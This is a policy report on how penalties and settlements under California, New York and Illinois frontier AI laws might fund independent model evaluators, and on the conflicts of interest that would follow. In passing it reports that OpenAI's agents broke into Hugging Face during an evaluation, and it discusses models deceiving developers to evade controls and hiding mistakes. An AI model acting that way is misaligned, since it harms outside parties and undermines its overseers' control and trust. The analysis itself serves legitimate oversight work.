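The three laws share most of their definitions. They cover companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to report them.

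SB 53 lists four kinds of violation by a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and breaking its own published safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk means a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

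New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalises the same four failures. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) penalises those four and also failing to hire an outside auditor each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

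| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Only the attorney general | The attorney general | Only the attorney general |
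| Destination in the statute | None | None | A fund linked to the attorney general |

Lawmakers in two of the states had considered much larger sums. The original RAISE Act set penalties of $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the lower figures into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislature also reduced the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million before passing it, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the earlier version, five violations could have cost a developer $50 million.

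Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act names an account for the penalties, so each state's general rules apply. In both states, those rules put the money under the legislature's oversight. Either legislature could then spend it on model testing or on something unrelated, such as road repairs.

The version of Illinois's SB 315 that passed the state Senate instead puts penalties into the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. This keeps the money closer to the office that brought the case. But the bill does not require anyone to spend it on AI, so a penalty for concealing a dangerous model failure could fund unrelated work.

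### No settlements yet

Only California could have brought a case by now, because the other two laws are not yet in force. As of October 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement under SB 53.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorneys general sent OpenAI a demand over the breach in August. A demand can lead to a lawsuit, but it does not establish a violation or oblige the company to pay.

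SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high threshold. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

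METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. To prove a reporting violation on this ground, California would have to show that the agents both attacked an outside company and deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was meant to draw out that behaviour, although a test of hacking skill doesn't necessarily test for deception.

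The state could instead allege that OpenAI broke its own safety framework or misled the public about following it. Those claims do not depend on the definition of an incident, but they would require evidence of what the company did internally. Employees could provide some of it, since SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

The public may learn little from the official incident reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information must be anonymous and aggregated. For example, a reader could see that developers had reported three incidents, but not which developers reported them.

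Cases over how chatbots affect their users may produce money sooner. On the day of the Meta settlement, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) predicted growing pressure on chatbot companies. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told reporters that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media. Such a case would probably rest on consumer protection law and harm to children, and would have little to do with the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53.

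### What would $5 million buy?

Suppose a developer omits the required risk assessment from its report on a new model, makes two false statements about following its safety framework, ignores the framework when it releases the model, and later fails to report a serious incident. Those are five violations of SB 53. If a court considered each one severe enough for the maximum penalty, the developer would owe $5 million. If the state spent $1 million on lawyers and experts for the case, $4 million would remain.

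A real settlement would probably bring in less. The developer could argue that its two false statements were really one, or that none of the violations deserved the maximum. But the state could try to count more violations, because SB 53 does not explain how to treat a continuing failure. If a developer left its framework unpublished for 100 days, the state might claim 100 violations and up to $100 million. The developer would reply that failing to publish one document is a single violation.

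The New York law gives developers there some support for the narrower count. It sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate disclosure statement about the company's ownership and contacts, but no daily penalty for a missing safety framework, which suggests that legislators did not intend one.

How many evaluations $4 million would pay for depends on their type. Running existing tests can be cheap. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, published in 2025, researchers led by a Princeton University team had AI agents make more than 21,000 attempts at tasks in areas such as coding and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, so $4 million would cover about a hundred sets of runs that size. But testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon also requires specialists, secure facilities and sometimes human volunteers for comparison.

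Staff would usually be a larger expense. An evaluator with 20 employees, each costing $300,000 a year including benefits and office space, would need $6 million a year before paying for computing. The $4 million would cover eight months. It is hard to hire good researchers for eight months, and a state could not promise that another penalty would fund them afterward.

A government institute costs far more. In 2023, the British government gave £100 million (about $125 million) in initial funding to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The money left from the five California violations would have covered roughly 3 percent of that.

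In New York or Illinois, the same five violations could cost the developer up to $13 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four. But it is unclear whether those four count as later violations if the state brings all five in a single case. If the higher cap applies only after an earlier judgment, the maximum drops to $5 million.

The three states together could collect up to $31 million from a developer, but only if its misconduct were serious, all three had authority over the same conduct, and each won the maximum penalty. That amount would fund a small evaluator for several years. The income would fall as compliance improved, and if every developer followed the law, the testing fund would receive nothing, even though their models might still need testing.

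SB 53 is also a weak source of income because it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress could end the penalties by passing a law that preempts them, so an evaluator relying on this money would depend on federal as well as state decisions.

### Adding consumer protection claims

An attorney general can use the state's general consumer protection law in the same case as its frontier AI law, because all three frontier AI laws leave existing legal remedies in place. California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts decide what counts as a violation from the circumstances, and they may count violations by the number of people a company misled.

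Suppose the developer in the example had advertised that outside experts had found its model safe, when no outside expert had tested it. If 100,000 Californians subscribed after seeing the advertisement and a court counted one violation per subscriber, the possible penalty would be much larger.

| Claim | Violations | Penalty per violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, at the cap | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |
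| Unfair competition law, at the cap | 100,000 | $2,500 | $250 million |
| Unfair competition law, at 1 percent of the cap | 100,000 | $25 | $2.5 million |

A court has wide discretion over the amount, and the table shows how much depends on that discretion. The $250 million figure would give the state bargaining power even if no judge was likely to award it, because a developer deciding whether to settle would have to consider the chance that a court would award a substantial part of the maximum.

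Consumer claims work best against public statements, because subscribers can rely on them. SB 53 also requires developers to send confidential summaries of certain risks to the Office of Emergency Services. If a developer failed to send one, no subscriber would have relied on it. The state could still treat the failure as an unlawful business practice, but a single violation would add only $2,500 in penalties.

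The extra legal claims also bring other people into the case. Subscribers who paid because of a false statement about safety may be entitled to refunds, and the usual arguments for paying victims first would apply to that money.

Even a large consumer penalty would not automatically fund an evaluator. California can use its share only for enforcement, which could include hiring an evaluator as an expert witness in a consumer protection case, but a general programme of model testing would be harder to justify. The attorney general could instead negotiate a settlement that requires the developer to pay an evaluator directly, though New York's ban on earmarks would normally prevent such a term there.

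### Charging developers every year

The RAISE Act creates a more regular source of money. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The department divides the office's operating costs among these developers, whether or not they have broken the law. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million.

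These fees cover the cost of "administering the obligations" in the Act. The office must review incident reports, receive summaries of risks from models that developers use internally, and publish a list of the developers that have filed, and it may also write rules. The office might be able to justify hiring outside technical experts for some of this work, but the Act does not require it to test models or make research grants. The legislature would probably have to widen the permitted uses of the fees before they could fund a regular testing programme.

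Illinois charges similar fees through its emergency management agency. SB 315 also requires each large developer to pay for an outside audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, but does not have to run its own tests of what the model can do. A developer might therefore pass the audit by following its procedures, even if they missed a dangerous capability.

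*A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a proposed ballot measure that would have created a seven-member AI safety commission and a California AI Safety Fund to pay for it. The fund would have received registration fees, civil penalties and annual assessments of up to 0.5 percent of a company's revenue from California. Some companies would have paid assessments based on their research spending in the state instead.

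A company with $1 billion in California revenue could have owed $5 million every year under this measure. That equals the maximum penalty for the five SB 53 violations, but collecting it would have required neither a lawsuit nor a violation. The measure also allowed fines of up to 20 percent of California revenue for certain violations, or $200 million for the same company.

The commission would have audited companies, investigated them and certified independent evaluators. The fund could pay only for carrying out the measure, and certifying evaluators did not mean paying them. The commission might have bought tests as part of an audit, but the analysis does not describe a grant programme. The analysis estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. If it cost $20 million a year, the $4 million left from the SB 53 case would fund it for about ten weeks.

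A companion measure covered AI companies with nonprofit or public benefit status. It would have created a separate commission within the state Department of Justice and charged the companies 1 to 2 percent of their California revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). A company with $1 billion in California revenue would have paid $10 million to $20 million a year. The commission would have reviewed each company's plan for keeping its public commitments and held annual competitions for better ideas.

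The analysts warned that both measures might lead companies to change their research or investment in California, which could affect tax revenue. This is a drawback of a state levy, because a developer can avoid a penalty by obeying the law but may be able to reduce a levy only by doing less business in the state.

Neither measure reached the ballot. Alexander Oldham, who proposed both, needed 546,651 valid signatures for each. He filed the AI Safety Fund measure in December 2025 and received permission to collect signatures in early February, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. He withdrew it three weeks later. State officials notified the counties of the withdrawal in Hackeling's *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026), and announced the companion measure's withdrawal the same day in Hackeling's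 *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A small share of privacy penalties

California's Consumer Privacy Fund already uses penalties to fund grants. After legal costs, it sets aside 9 percent of its money for grants, and the privacy statute divides that share equally among three categories: nonprofits that protect consumer privacy, organisations that teach children about online privacy, and law enforcement projects against international fraud involving data breaches.

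AI model testing is not on the list. The legislature could copy the arrangement for SB 53, but the percentage would matter a lot. Nine percent of the $4 million in the example is $360,000, or $120,000 for each of three purposes. That is less than half the yearly cost of one employee at the imagined evaluator. Raising the evaluator's share to 50 percent would provide $2 million. A similar fund would also suit New York, where the legislature has to approve the spending anyway.

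### What the states obtained from OpenAI in 2025

Attorneys general had more leverage over OpenAI in 2025 than SB 53's penalties would have given them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general can go to court to protect charitable assets. When the company wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was headquartered.

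The two offices agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model.

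The foundation also announced it would spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI risks. The second purpose could include independent evaluation, but the states did not secure a fixed amount for it. One-thousandth of the foundation's shares would have been worth about $130 million, slightly more than the British taskforce received to start work. The foundation would have had to sell the shares or borrow against them to pay researchers, and their value could have fallen before it did so.

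This kind of bargain is hard to repeat. The states could set conditions because a charity owned part of the business and the company wanted to change the arrangement. They would not have the same power over a developer that had always been an ordinary company. They could ask OpenAI for more if it sought another major change to the charity's interest, but an evaluator could not rely on that for yearly income.

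### Would a Digital Resilience Fund pay for model testing?

In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published Laroia and Slaiman's more general plan for technology settlements. They propose a Digital Resilience Fund. Attorneys general, acting alone or together, would pay part of their settlements into the fund, which a nonprofit, a public foundation or a state grant programme could run.

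The fund's most developed purpose is public education. It would pay for advertising about harmful technology, lessons in schools and libraries, guides for teachers when new risks appear, and campaigns telling workers about their rights. It would also fund research into how AI tools affect people's behaviour and mental well-being, and how to prevent harm. The fund would turn the findings into public advice and proposals for new laws.

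This research would mainly study users. A grantee might test whether a warning leads teenagers to spend less time with a chatbot. A frontier evaluator would instead give a model difficult hacking tasks to find out whether it could attack a computer network without human help. Even a successful study of warnings might reveal nothing about that ability.

The last item in the proposal comes closer to model testing. States would pool settlement money to build a shared team of investigators and technical specialists that would have "auditing capacity" and could monitor the market. The team could examine frontier models if states asked it to, but its purpose would be to support lawsuits and regulation, and it would work for the officials who bring the cases. Paying an independent evaluator to publish its own findings would require a separate grant programme.

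The fund's focus follows from the harms that concern Laroia and Slaiman, which include AI-induced psychosis, bullying with fabricated images, chatbots that coach users towards suicide, and falling literacy among children. Education and research on users would fit a settlement over any of these. It would be harder to explain why money from a case about a chatbot's effect on children should pay for tests involving biological weapons.

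By contrast, if an SB 53 settlement involved a developer that had hidden a serious model failure, money for outside testing could help uncover the next failure. A campaign telling young people to "touch grass", one of the fund's suggested messages, would do much less to repair the harm.

The likely sums also favor spending on model testing over advertising. The proposal cites state settlements of $391.5 million and $700 million with Google, and $1.4 billion with Meta. Settlements that large could pay for national advertising, but SB 53's penalties could not, since the tobacco foundation spent $112.7 million on its campaign in a single year. A few million dollars would buy little advertising but could pay for useful tests of one or two models.

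Two of the proposal's examples are more relevant to model testing than its education plans are. Volkswagen's settlement over cheating on emissions tests put $2.7 billion into an environmental trust, which helped replace old diesel engines. In 2026, the San Francisco Bay Area's air quality agency started a fund that directs pollution penalties to local health projects. The Bay Area fund is closer to what SB 53 would need, because it can combine penalties from many cases instead of depending on one large settlement.

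Laroia and Slaiman expect some resistance from attorneys general, whose offices often rely on settlement money to cover costs. They answer that the fund's research could reveal new targets for enforcement. This argument is stronger for model testing than for most of the education they propose. If an evaluator found that a model lacked a safeguard its developer had publicly described, the attorney general would have evidence for an SB 53 case.

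## What conflicts of interest would arise if settlements paid for AI safety evaluation?

The evaluators most likely to receive settlement money already depend on AI developers. METR, the nonprofit that reported on the Hugging Face attack, has not taken money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, usually charges the companies it evaluates. Settlement money could replace a developer's fees, but it would not give an evaluator access to unreleased models. It would also make evaluators depend on attorneys general, who sue the same developers, run for election and often need settlement money for their own offices.

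### What evaluators accept from developers

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR's *Why donate?* explains that METR cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR accepts access and "significant free tokens", the units of text developers use to price model use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied them. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on each company.

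Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates, though it accepts payment for the evaluations. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

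Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and it planned to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Apollo could therefore end up testing a developer that is also its customer. One of the board's three seats belongs to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

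Philanthropy still supports some of Apollo's research. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant made before Apollo had shareholders. A similar grant from a settlement could now benefit private investors as well as the public, and an attorney general would have to explain that benefit.

University groups have no common policy on conflicts of interest. In the Buzz case, two university centres got a significant share of their budgets from Google. A computer science group may also need a developer's computing credits or hope that the developer will hire its graduates, and neither tie would appear in a list of donations. Government institutes need settlement money least because taxpayers fund them, but they too rely on developers to let them test models before release.

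### California's new rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Both allow the company under examination to pay for the work.

SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The organisation must report each year any change in funding that bears on its independence. The state can set procedures for suspending an organisation whose conflicts of interest impair that independence.

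AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for a narrower kind of work. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. These audits would probably include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but perhaps not testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

The law bans auditors from taking work if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review systems they helped build or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous twelve months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead.

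The rule on auditors moving to developers is weaker. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, but she can start work there the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have required a twelve-month wait. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has some reason to be agreeable, even if she waits until the audit ends to apply.

These laws will come too late for the first settlements. The state has until January 2028 to write its criteria under SB 813 and until January 2029 to open the AB 1405 registry. An attorney general who settled with a developer in 2027 would have to judge an evaluator's independence without the criteria or the registry.

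### The developer helps to choose its evaluator

Because a settlement needs the developer's signature, the developer may be able to influence who receives the money. Suppose a state accuses a developer of concealing a serious incident, and the developer offers $3 million for outside testing if the state accepts the firm that already tests its models. The attorney general, who would like to announce a result, might agree because the firm knows the systems and could begin within weeks. The developer could make a favourable evaluation more likely without asking the firm for any favours, by proposing the firm whose past reports caused it the least trouble.

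The developer could also influence the choice of tests. For example, it could steer money toward studying how polite a chatbot is to teenagers, which would sound like safety research but would not investigate the concealed failure.

There is a practical case for giving the developer a limited role in choosing its evaluator. An evaluator that the company distrusts may get slow answers and minimal access, and the company has a fair interest in keeping its trade secrets from competitors. Meta and the states will choose their auditor jointly. These concerns support letting the developer object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as poor security, but not letting it pick the candidates, as Google helped to do in the Buzz case.

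Evaluators' own funding policies might also keep them from accepting settlement money. If the developer paid Apollo directly, the payment might look like the kind of grant that Apollo refuses from companies it evaluates, unless the parties wrote it as a contract for specific tests. METR would have to decide whether settlement money paid directly by a developer was "funding from AI companies". The 1998 tobacco settlement addressed a similar concern by describing the companies' payments as made on behalf of the states. Without similar wording, the evaluators with the strictest rules might decline the money and leave it to those with looser ones.

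Once the SB 813 list exists, a settlement could limit the choice to organisations on it. Developers will have had some influence on the list too, because the working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of the bill that would have given the attorney general or a delegate a seat on a commission that set standards for assessing AI models. That would have let an official who might later fund an evaluator, or call it as a witness, help write its rules.

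### Keeping access to unreleased models

METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that companies had given it access and computing credits but no formal commitments. A developer can withdraw access from an evaluator in that position without breaking any promise. A grant does not change this, because the developer still decides who sees a model before release.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, a few months before the developer plans to release a successor. If the evaluator reports this bluntly, the developer might not invite it to test the successor. The evaluator could soften the report without writing anything false, for example by describing the behaviour as rare or by putting it in an appendix after many pages of reassuring results.

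Outsiders would struggle to notice if a conflict of interest affected an evaluation, because evaluators keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a restricted internal group may see. The policy covers non-public access, relationships with developers, and funding, among other things. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy by default and requires a reason to lower it. Developers would not share unreleased models without such rules, and some test results could help an attacker. But readers who can't see what an evaluator left out can't tell whether it was withheld for these reasons or out of deference to the developer.

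Developers have a reason to tolerate criticism, because approval from an evaluator that approves everything is worth little to customers or regulators. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described serious misconduct by OpenAI's agents, even though OpenAI had given METR access and free tokens. An evaluator can therefore publish bad news about a company it relies on. But the break-in was already public by then, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by denying METR access. Publishing a fault that nobody else knew about would be a harder test of independence.

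### Paying evaluators from penalties

An evaluator that relies on developers may be too lenient, but one paid from a fund that grows with each penalty would be tempted to be too harsh. Suppose California put half of every SB 53 penalty into a fund for outside testing, and an evaluator reported that a developer had skipped a test promised in its safety framework. If the state then collected $1 million, the fund would gain $500,000, whereas it would gain nothing from a report of full compliance.

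The arrangement might satisfy SB 813's ban on terms that tie payment to results, because no contract would promise the evaluator a bonus. It would still reward the evaluator for finding violations, but less directly. The reward also shrinks as more evaluators share the fund. If ten divided it equally, the one that found the violation would receive $50,000 of the extra money.

SB 53 limits the problem further because it penalises poor disclosure and broken commitments, not a dangerous model in itself. An evaluator's discovery of a dangerous new ability might therefore lead to no penalty. Even a finding that suggested a violation would bring money into the fund only if the state took up the case and the developer settled or lost.

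The temptation is therefore more likely to affect what evaluators choose to study than how honestly they report the results. An evaluator could spend its time comparing companies' public promises with their behaviour, where violations are easiest to prove, and neglect harder research into what the next generation of models may be able to do. The comparison would be useful, but a safety fund that paid for nothing else would miss many of the dangers that led legislators to write these laws.

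### Reports that become evidence

An evaluator's report could also end up in a lawsuit. If California tried to prove that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had deceived OpenAI, METR's account of their behaviour would be an obvious first source of evidence.

A developer that expects this may share less. Its lawyers might tell engineers to answer only written questions, or to withhold internal records that would explain a strange result. A confidentiality agreement might not protect the evaluator's files, because an attorney general can use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI itself. An evaluator that depended on state settlement money would find it especially hard to persuade engineers that it was not helping the state build its next case.

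Settlement funding could also make an evaluator a weaker witness. Cheryl Healton's testimony against the tobacco companies called for some caution because settlement money had paid for her foundation, and a developer's lawyers would make the same point about an evaluator with a state grant.

However, the developer faces much of this risk whoever pays, because the state could also subpoena a report that the developer had commissioned. Under SB 813, if a lawsuit is brought over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if the auditor followed a standard recognised under the law. A good report could therefore help the developer in court, which gives it a reason to cooperate with evaluators and another reason to prefer lenient ones.

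### Favouritism and publicity

An attorney general can use a grant to reward people who have helped the office or may help the attorney general in the next election. Mike Hunter sent most of the Purdue settlement to the university he had attended. The choice had a sound medical justification, and nothing shows that loyalty decided it, but no competing applicant had a chance to argue that its plan was better.

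An attorney general can have closer ties to a university than a degree from it. A Bloomberg-funded centre at New York University places lawyers in attorneys general's offices to work on climate cases, and pays them. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns against what it regards as excessive lawsuits, objects to this arrangement. If a university lent AI specialists to a state in the same way and then applied for settlement money, the attorney general would be judging an applicant that supplied some of the office's staff. Those specialists might also have helped bring the case that produced the money.

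Publicity could distort the work more gradually. An attorney general who has called a developer reckless would benefit more from an alarming report in the month before an election than from one that finds the developer's safeguards work. The official could announce the alarming report at a press conference and leave the other on a website, without changing the findings of either. An evaluator hoping for a second grant would notice which report the official promoted.

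Letting legislators choose the recipients would not remove politics, since they also have friends and face elections. But they tend to debate grants in public before paying them, while a settlement usually becomes public with the recipient already chosen.

### AI companies fund both parties' campaign groups

Developers can also support attorneys general more directly, by donating to the Democratic Attorneys General Association and the Republican Attorneys General Association, which raise money to elect their parties' candidates. Moore (2026) traced these donations through the groups' IRS disclosures in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, an investigation for the news site Sludge. Technology companies that develop AI models had given the two groups more than $2 million combined since the start of 2025, more than half of it in the few months before the article appeared in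 July 2026.

The table adds up the donations Moore reported from six developers, from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Company | Democratic group | Republican group |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $280,000 | More than $125,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 |
| Google | $300,000 | More than $250,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None reported |

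The Amazon and Google totals for the Republican group are incomplete because both companies also gave it unspecified amounts in 2025. Waymo, Google's sibling company, gave the Democratic group another $25,000. In the second quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon each gave the same amount to both parties' groups, which suggests they wanted good relations with whoever held office.

Some of the donations were awkwardly timed. In April 2025, OpenAI made its first donation to the group that helps elect Democratic attorneys general. Six months later, the Democratic attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the company's restructuring. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to block a law on disclosing training data. In January, Bonta ordered xAI to stop distributing sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model. A judge refused in March to suspend the disclosure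 law, and in May xAI gave $25,000 to the same Democratic group.

None of this proves that a donation changed a decision. The money went to national groups, not to the officials' own offices, and Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's donations to the Democratic group were similar to those of past years. The donations also didn't stop attorneys general from acting against OpenAI. James, a Democrat, led the subpoena to the company, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued it the same month. But the public doesn't see the cases that attorneys general quietly drop, so these examples can't settle whether donations affect their decisions. Neither group answered Moore's questions about the donations.

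If an attorney general chose a lenient evaluator and the developer in the case had donated to the official's party group, opponents could portray the choice as a favour. A donation from a rival developer would raise the suspicion that the official had chosen a strict evaluator to help the rival, because a company can benefit when the state pays for hard tests of its competitor.

### Offices that rely on settlements

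Attorneys general also use settlements to pay for their own work, so money given to an evaluator could have funded their next investigation. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) has collected such money for years. According to NAAG's *VW Settlement Fund Rules and Regulations* (2020), Volkswagen paid NAAG $20 million for "consumer protection oversight, training and enforcement" and to reimburse the states' costs. NAAG runs another fund for financial and consumer cases with money from the National Mortgage Settlement and later settlements.

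Any attorney general can apply for grants from these funds, and a bipartisan committee of attorneys general decides which applications to approve. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection* explains that the grants cover training, research and some of the cost of investigations. Where the law permits, an applicant must agree to try to repay the grant if the case brings in money. Legal Newsline's *Montana AG to colleagues* describes a loop in which settlements finance investigations that lead to more settlements.

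The sums are large compared with the ordinary income of the attorneys general's association. The American Tort Reform Association put that group's annual dues at about $70,000 per state, or $3.5 million if all fifty paid. *State AGs Call on National Org to Return Funds to States* (American Tort Reform Association, 2022) reports that the group's assets had passed $280 million by 2022, when a dozen attorneys general questioned why it needed to keep so much.

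Eight Republican attorneys general had already complained about the $15 million NAAG received from the consulting firm McKinsey's opioid settlement. That was nearly double what some states got, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Eight Republican AGs Express Concerns About Perceived Liberal Partisanship at NAAG* (2022). Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul replied that the money had replenished the financial services fund, repaid states' documented costs and helped create a public archive of documents, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Defend NAAG*.

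Some of the criticism was inaccurate. The American Tort Reform Association claimed that NAAG had also received $140 million from a verdict against lead paint makers in Rhode Island. Raoul denied that NAAG had ever received such a sum and pointed out that the verdict had been overturned on appeal.

Other critics questioned who owned the money. Montana's attorney general wrote in *Knudsen Letter to NAAG* (Knudsen, 2023) that the association could no longer be trusted to hold his state's assets. Montana argued in its *Complaint* that the settlement funds, worth more than $100 million, included public money that NAAG had to invest as Montana law required. Utah brought a similar suit in 2023 over $100 million from the tobacco settlement, and dropped it after NAAG changed its governance and financial oversight, according to *AG Reyes Dismisses Lawsuit Against NAAG* (Utah Attorney General's Office).

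An AI evaluation fund inside this system would belong to people whose job is to bring cases. They might favour evaluators whose work stands up in court over those doing slower science, and would have little use for a study showing that a developer had behaved well. Enforcement money also benefits the public, since a small state could hardly afford to investigate a company the size of OpenAI without help. That is a good argument for NAAG's grants, but not for treating a litigation fund as a source of independent research.

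### Does the sponsor affect the result?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsorship affects research findings, because companies and public bodies sponsor trials of similar products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

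The reviewers did not find that the sponsored studies were generally worse on the usual measures of quality. Even when its trials are well run, a company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak alternative or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also mainly sponsor trials of products it has good reason to expect to work, in which case part of the gap is not bias.

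The gap can be far wider when authors have to weigh a body of evidence. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied 106 review articles on passive smoking in a 1998 paper, *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. Among articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the rest. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, rather than changing anyone's mind with money, but the articles misled readers either way.

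AI evaluation involves both kinds of work. A sponsor has little room to influence a count of how many hacking tasks a model completed, except through the choice of tasks. It has a lot of room to influence a judgement about whether the model is safe enough to release, which is closer to the passive smoking reviews.

Both studies concern sponsors with a product to defend, and neither measured what happens when the money comes from a penalty and a state official chooses the recipient. A state with a case to win might push findings in the other direction, but the size of that effect is unknown.

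### Compared with fees from the developer

These conflicts would matter more if most evaluators did not already have them. A developer that pays an evaluator by contract can hire someone else next time. California's two new laws accept that arrangement, and Illinois will require it for yearly audits from 2028. By contrast, a developer that has agreed to a settlement payment cannot withhold it because a report was unwelcome.

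Suppose an evaluator's annual budget is $6 million, with $2 million coming from each of three developers. If it lost one of them, it would have to dismiss about a third of its staff. A $4 million settlement grant would replace that income for two years. Even if the evaluator never spent the grant, it could write a harsher report knowing that it could keep its staff if the developer left.

The protection would weaken as the settlement money ran out. An evaluator in the second year of a two-year grant would already be thinking about which developers might hire it in the third year. A single penalty under SB 53 is too small to delay that concern for long.

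METR would gain less from settlement money than an evaluator paid by developers, because it has no developer fees to replace. Its donors may have their own views about AI, and some may find alarming results more persuasive than reassuring ones. But METR relies on a wide range of independent donors, so a grant chosen by one attorney general could make it less independent.

Settlement money can leave a developer with little influence over evaluations of models already on sale. The evaluator can buy access like any other customer and publish what it finds, provided the developer's terms of use allow the tests. But before release, when a warning would do the most good, the developer still controls access, however large the grant.

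## Which payment arrangements keep a funded evaluator independent?

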